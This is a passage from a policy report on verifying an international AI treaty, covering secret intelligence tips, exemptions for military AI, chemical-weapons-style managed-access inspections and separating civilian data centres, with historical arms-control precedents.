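The International Criminal Court copied the idea and soon encountered its main weakness, which is that a tip may contain something that helps the accused. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the prosecutor held more than 200 confidential documents that might have helped the defence, most of them from the United Nations. The suppliers had not agreed to let the defence see them or, in most cases, even the judges, who halted the trial in June 2008. In *The Prosecutor v. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo* (2008), the appeal judges upheld the halt and decided that the trial judges must be able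 to read such documents but could not pass them to the defence without the supplier's consent. The suppliers then gave the judges full access, and the trial began in January 2009.

| Arrangement | What the accused's side reads | Who controls the secrecy | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, Airbus and Boeing | The documents, through approved persons | The supplier; the panel settles objections | The judges may infer that the missing document is damaging |
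| *A. and Others* | Specific allegations; a special advocate reads the rest | The tribunal's judges | A decision resting on vague allegations and secret evidence is unlawful |
| *Kadi II* | At least a summary of reasons | The EU's judges | They disregard reasons that nobody has substantiated |
| UN Ombudsperson | Published reasons, then a summary of the analysis | The supplier and the sanctions committee | The Ombudsperson works with whatever others provide |
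| Rule 70 | Everything the prosecutor uses in court, but not the leads | The supplier; judges check only that the information came in confidence | The prosecutor has to find other evidence |

### A state is not a defendant

The European Convention on Human Rights protects people and private organisations, so State A could not rely on the detention cases for itself. It could appeal to sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that member states have the same legal standing. That principle supports a claim that both governments should see the same papers, as they do at the WTO. But it equally supports State B's refusal to open its intelligence files, since neither government can order the other to do so.

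In 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case about mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. Britain refused to produce some naval orders, saying they were secret, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. They also accepted that a state has trouble finding direct proof when its rival controls the territory, and should therefore be freer to rely on inference. A compliance body could likewise rely more on inference about a military site it couldn't enter.

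A company or an individual has a stronger claim. Suppose the body found that State A's developer had helped to hide a run, and asked the parties to freeze its assets. If the developer challenged the freeze in an EU court, the judges could annul it, as they annulled Kadi's, unless someone substantiated the reasons for it. The treaty should therefore give companies at least what *Kadi II* requires. Otherwise, some parties will be unable to carry out its sanctions.

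The body should also write to the company directly, because State A might keep the allegation from the company or prefer to let it take the blame. The company's version of the letter would have to leave out military details that State A knows and the company doesn't.

### State B's tip under three rules

If the body disclosed the tip in full, State A could answer every point, but its security service would also learn that an engineer had talked. State B would then probably never send another tip. Full disclosure suits evidence that doesn't depend on a secret source, such as records of chip sales or the inspectors' own measurements.

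State A's summary can be more detailed than the public's, because State A already knows where its site is and how many chips it has. The summary only has to hide the source, but that still limits the detail. Suppose 200 people work at the site, 40 of them are on duty each day, and shifts are random. If the summary listed three dates on which the engineer had seen suspicious jobs, only one or two of the other 199 people would, on average, have worked on all three, leaving State A with two or three suspects. If it gave only the hundred-day period, State A could not use the dates to single anyone out.

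The longer period would still let State A defend itself. An allegation that it performed about 9 × 10^25 undeclared operations at the named site during those hundred days gives enough detail about place, time and size for State A to answer it from its job records. An allegation only that "State A has trained undeclared models" would not be enough. The summary should also name the rule that State A is said to have broken, describe the kind of evidence in general terms, and identify the party independent of State B that has tested it.

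The body could instead follow Rule 70 and use the tip only to trigger an inspection. It could then show State A what the inspectors found without exposing the engineer. If 7.2 million chip-hours remained unexplained, the body could list the jobs it doubted and give State A thirty days to explain them. For a job listed as weather simulation, State A might produce the forecasts.

An inspection can make a state or company suspect that somebody has informed on it, though random inspections would help to hide the reason for a visit. Suppose the body inspects 15 of State A's 200 sites at random each year, as well as every site it receives a tip about, and State A thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has informed on a particular site. When inspectors arrive there, State A should raise its estimate to about 41%. Without random inspections, the estimate would be 100%.

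Because of what happened in Lubanga's case, someone independent of both states also has to read the whole tip for anything that helps State A. For example, the engineer might have said that he never saw the run himself, or that a colleague thought the chips were doing ordinary army work. If the tip contains such a point, the body should ask State B for permission to pass it on to State A in a form that protects the engineer. If State B refuses, the body should suspend any finding against State A that the point could weaken.

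The best general rule for tips seems to be to use them only to trigger inspections, and to give the accused a summary as soon as the body wants to rely on the tip itself. This rule fails if State A keeps the inspectors out. The body could then find that State A had refused access, which needs no secret evidence, and draw what inferences it could from electricity records and chip purchases. To find that a hidden training run took place, it would need State B's permission to send State A the summary, and an independent reader who had tested the tip.

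## Access to military and classified AI programmes

State A could avoid the question of evidence altogether by replying that the treaty gives inspectors no business at an army site. Drafters have four ways to deal with that reply:

- They can leave military AI out. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence.
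- They can cover it but let the parties check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. Scher and Thiergart's study can be read as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could do this for AI.
- They can admit international inspectors under managed access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a US–China agreement under which a joint secretariat could request such visits.
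- They can verify only that declared civilian computing isn't diverted to forbidden work, which is how the IAEA began. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, advises states to start with an incomplete system whose gaps they can close later, and civilian data centres would be the easiest place to start.

### Leaving military AI out

An exemption makes a treaty much easier to sign. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year exempted underground tests,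 and both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

That exemption at least had a clear boundary, since everyone agrees on what "underground" means, but military AI has no such boundary. State A could bring almost any training run under a military exemption by transferring the building to its army. Models can move from civilian to military use just as easily. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a military model may be a commercial one given some further training (fine-tuning) on military data.

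The harm an exemption does depends on which of these activities it covers. Suppose the army fine-tunes State A's declared model using 1% of the original computation, or 10^23 operations. At the rate per chip assumed throughout this report, 3,300 chips would finish in a day. Exempting that work would hardly loosen a limit on the size of training runs, because the original run would still count, but exempting runs that train a model from scratch would make the limit pointless.

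Rules on safety testing are harder to protect. An army could take a commercial model that had passed the treaty's biological test and train away its refusals in an afternoon. If the great powers insist on an exemption, it should cover running models and fine-tuning them with up to a fixed number of operations, and the treaty should state that its test results don't show what an army's version can do.

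### The rule for submarine fuel

The exemption for nuclear submarine fuel is narrower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, mainly submarine reactors. The IAEA's Director General therefore included an exemption in the note that the agency's negotiators used to draft the standard safeguards agreement, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023).

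Paragraph 14 of that agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, appears in the copy kept by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. It works as follows:

1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It makes clear that it has not already promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will make a weapon from it during the exemption.
2. The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or the circumstances in which inspections will stop. The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it.
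3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the exempted material, and of any exports.
4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

No country has yet concluded an arrangement with the IAEA for monitoring submarine fuel, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks, but governments disagree about who should decide the terms. In September 2026 Britain argued, also on behalf of Australia and the United States, that each state may deal with the agency in confidence and that the board will see the finished arrangement (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026)). In November China's ambassador told the IAEA's board that all member states should have a say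 in how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate this, as VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports. An AI treaty should name the body that approves exemptions, or the first request will cause the same dispute.

The former IAEA official Tariq Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole and objects in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) that the agency loses track of material it had been following, which creates a risk that the state will divert it. The rule would be even weaker in an AI treaty. Inspectors can measure nuclear fuel when it comes back and compare it with what went out, but a chip looks the same whether it was used that year for payroll or for a forbidden model.

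The treaty would therefore have to limit what the chips can do before they leave the inspectors' sight. State A might be allowed to withdraw its 30,000 chips only after engineers had split them into small groups with slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart also want developers to start early on chips that can do only selected work, such as running finished models. An army that wanted AI mainly for translation or image recognition would lose little by accepting such chips, but it would give up the option of training a large model in an emergency, and some governments would refuse for that reason alone.

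### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure, with time limits counted in hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country. The text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

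1. **The request.** The accusing state identifies the site, the rule it suspects the other state of breaking and the information behind its suspicion. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No citizen of either state may be on the team.
2. **The perimeter.** The accusing state draws a line around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused state has 24 hours to propose a different line, which must enclose the whole of the first one and should normally run close to it.
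3. **The exits.** From hour 12 at the latest, the accused state records every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors must reach the site by hour 36. They then watch the exits themselves and may inspect departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.
4. **The negotiation.** If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's line stands. It must let the inspectors inside by hour 108 whatever happens.
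5. **The visit.** The two sides negotiate which places the inspectors enter and what they do there. The hosts may remove papers from offices, put covers over equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. They may also let the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, at random. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
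6. **The substitute.** If the hosts hide something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has nothing to do with the suspected breach. They might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. **The end.** The visit lasts at most 84 hours unless the hosts agree to more. The inspectors' report has to assess how much access they got and how far it allowed them to do their job.

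Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state hosting an inspection may take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe went further and let a state refuse a challenge inspection, provided it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no prohibited equipment. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that the US government was by then moving towards a similar right of refusal for chemical weapons. The final convention doesn't contain one, but the 1998 US law that implements it lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

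British officials who had run trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the hosts prepared carefully (workshop proceedings in Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The conclusion is more credible because protecting secrets was a main purpose of the British trials. But the hosts had no breach to hide, and the trials that various countries had held by then used teams of only about ten people.

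### Managed access in a data centre

Some of these techniques would work at State A's military site. Inspectors could count covered racks from a doorway and see whether fast cables joined them. Other techniques, such as logging off the computers, would fail. Chemical inspectors lose little when computers are logged off, because their evidence is in the pipes and the soil, but in a data centre most of the evidence is on the computers.

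Timing is a bigger problem. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of transport and talks, State A could have five days between learning which site the inspectors wanted to see and letting them in. Nerve agent may leave traces in the ground for years, but a training run leaves only files. An officer can delete these in minutes, or carry them out on a memory card because the inspectors may not search people. An AI treaty would need much shorter deadlines, and State A would need to have lodged a commitment to the site's logs before anyone complained.

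With such logs, random selection would work better than it does with buildings. The undeclared 9 × 10^25 operations that State B alleges would have kept all 30,000 chips busy for the full hundred days, so inspectors could choose any five days and find traces of the run on each, while seeing only a twentieth of State A's schedule. Smaller runs are harder to find. A run a tenth of that size would fit into ten days, and five random days would include at least one of those ten only about 42% of the time.

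A reader could learn something about the army's plans from even five days of job lists. If translation work for one language had tripled in a month, a foreign officer could guess where State A expected trouble. The hosts could hide the names and show only each job's size and whether it was training, but the inspectors would then have to open a few jobs to check that the labels were accurate.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more breaches, but they would also let inspectors infer more about legitimate work, and State A would respond by showing them less. The inspectors would be less sure of their findings, and politicians at home who opposed the treaty could use that doubt to demand still more access. Limiting in advance what inspectors may run on the records, preferably to an agreed program that returns only a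 yes or no, would slow this cycle, although someone would still have to vouch for the records used as input.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, even though the procedure makes one hard to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote.

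By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Tucker writes that politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return all influence a government's decision to request one. The risk that inspectors will find nothing seems likely to matter as much, because the accused state can then say that they have cleared it. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions.

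*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) credits the OPCW with also settling many shortcomings by gentler methods: informal clarification, technical help and deadlines for correcting them. Trapp thinks this worked well until chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury divided the members. States now prefer other tools even in serious cases. In November 2026, for example, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

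An accuser also has to get its accusation upheld. According to Trapp, the negotiators never fully settled whether the Council or each government decides that a state has broken the rules. If the Council decides, it needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 of 41. A state with powerful friends can avoid being found in violation even after an unfavourable report, which is one reason why, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, nobody challenges it.

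Under one proposal, anomalies in computing data would trigger AI inspections automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation. A state that suspected a violation could then avoid exposing an informant, such as an engineer, and provoking a return inspection. But if the trigger were published, a state could cheat while staying below it. If a site's electricity use had to jump by 20% before inspectors came, for example, the state could raise it by 15%. Inspectors would therefore also need to make some random visits, with military sites among those that could be selected.

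### The protocol the United States rejected

A state may refuse inspectors even when the confidentiality rules are careful. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. By early 2000 the confidentiality provisions were nearly complete. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces them, with only ten passages still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

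The draft closely followed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state that supplied information would classify it, only people who needed the information would have access, and a commission would hear disputes about leaks. The draft was stricter on one point, because an inspected state could block a staff member's clearance for information about it by objecting in writing within 30 days, whereas the OPCW only has to notify the state. The organisation would also have kept records for ten years of who opened which file.

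In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials were especially worried about the risk to work on defences against biological weapons. The negotiations collapsed the next month. In September the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs. Officials said the agencies built both to study the threat.

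No grading system could have protected those projects. Confidentiality rules govern what an organisation does with information it has received, but the government was concerned that foreign inspectors might see the projects at all. An inspector who walked into that plant would have learned that it existed, however securely the organisation stored his notes.

Mahley's argument that inspections are unlikely to catch a cheat is weaker for an AI treaty than it was for biology. A dangerous germ can grow in a small room, but a training run of the alleged size is much harder to hide. The argument that inspections could expose legitimate secrets is at least as strong. Defensive and offensive cyber work can use the same model, and a visit might reveal a programme that the treaty permits but the government has never admitted.

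The chemical negotiators prepared their industry better. Greco describes regular meetings in Geneva with chemical companies, whose associations declared support for the treaty in principle, and trial inspections that several countries ran during the negotiations. AI negotiators could do the same with defence ministries, which would need to test the inspections on a few of their own clusters before the text was final. If a ministry decided that it could not accept any form of access, the drafters would find out before they had spent years on the text.

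### Watching the gate

The American and Soviet inspectors who watched the gates at Votkinsk and in Utah had no right to look around inside the factories. Greco reports that the United States had refused more intrusive inspections at missile factories for security reasons. The treaty also did not provide for challenge inspections of undeclared sites.

This was enough because a missile is large and has to leave the factory by road or rail. A data centre's product can leave through a cable or in somebody's pocket, but its hardware can't leave unnoticed. State A's 30,000 chips would fill 3,750 servers of eight chips each, which at about 130 kilograms a server would weigh almost 500 tonnes. Officers from State B living outside the fence could confirm that State A had not doubled the cluster or emptied the building before an inspection, but they would not learn anything about what the chips were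 computing.

Baker thinks that with enough preparation the secrecy problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators handled. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and he notes that every strong nuclear verification system followed a weaker one. He finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, though his count would miss any violation that was never discovered. On this reasoning, a guard at the gate is a sensible first step for military AI, because an army can accept one without showing any of its work. Further steps might not follow for some years.

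### Building civilian data centres apart

If the body verified only civilian computing, it would check that declared civilian data centres did declared civilian work and would not inspect State A's army. Baker reports that the IAEA repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities when it relied mainly on declarations, although every weapons programme it missed came to light or ended before producing a bomb.

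A treaty could make large civilian AI data centres easier to inspect by requiring states to build them away from military sites and keep military work out of them. Inspectors could then read a civilian centre's logs without seeing military jobs. Companies would have less reason to hide where their data centres are, and an attack on a military centre would be less likely to cut off a hospital's computing services.

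Under a 2006 plan agreed with the United States, India divided its nuclear facilities into civilian and military ones and offered 14 of its 22 power reactors operating or under construction for IAEA inspection. India chose which reactors to offer. Critics argued that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. Similarly, foreign AI chips in civilian data centres could free domestic chips for military use.

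Separation would also be expensive, because militaries rent computing from the same companies as civilian customers. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to offer land on military bases for data centres, which would bring military and civilian computing closer together. A cheaper form of separation would let one company serve both kinds of customer from separate halls, each with its own power supply and cables, so that inspectors could check the civilian hall and measure what went into the military hall.

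Under either version, a contractor could train a model for the army in a civilian data hall and hand over the file, so the limit on training runs would have to apply to every run there, whoever the customer was.

### What each answer would do for State A's site

| Answer | What somebody could say about State B's allegation | What State A would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Leave military AI out | The declared site could not have performed 10^26 operations | Nothing about the army |
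| Let the parties check each other | How many chips entered or left the army site while State B's officers were there | Traffic at the gate, seen by its rival |
| Managed access | Whether the records for random days show the alleged run, and how far State A cooperated | A sample of the army's work, seen by a few inspectors |
| Check civilian computing only | No declared civilian chips did undeclared work | Civilian records only |

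Only managed access bears directly on the allegation, and it works only if State A protected its logs before the dispute began. State A would be more likely to accept it if inspections were capped, for example at three visits a year to military sites and five random days at each. The number would be as much a political judgement as the three annual inspections Khrushchev offered, or the seven Washington sought, in the nuclear test-ban talks.

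The obligation could also be lighter. In Daley's example, the two countries only have to declare large training runs in advance and let the secretariat monitor them, with no cap on their size. Under such a treaty, State A could have complied by announcing that its army would train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, without stating the purpose, and the inspectors would have had to confirm little more than the size. Daley admits that the bargain suits a country that fears being surprised. If State A expected a short lead in AI to become permanent, it would have good reason not to announce the run.
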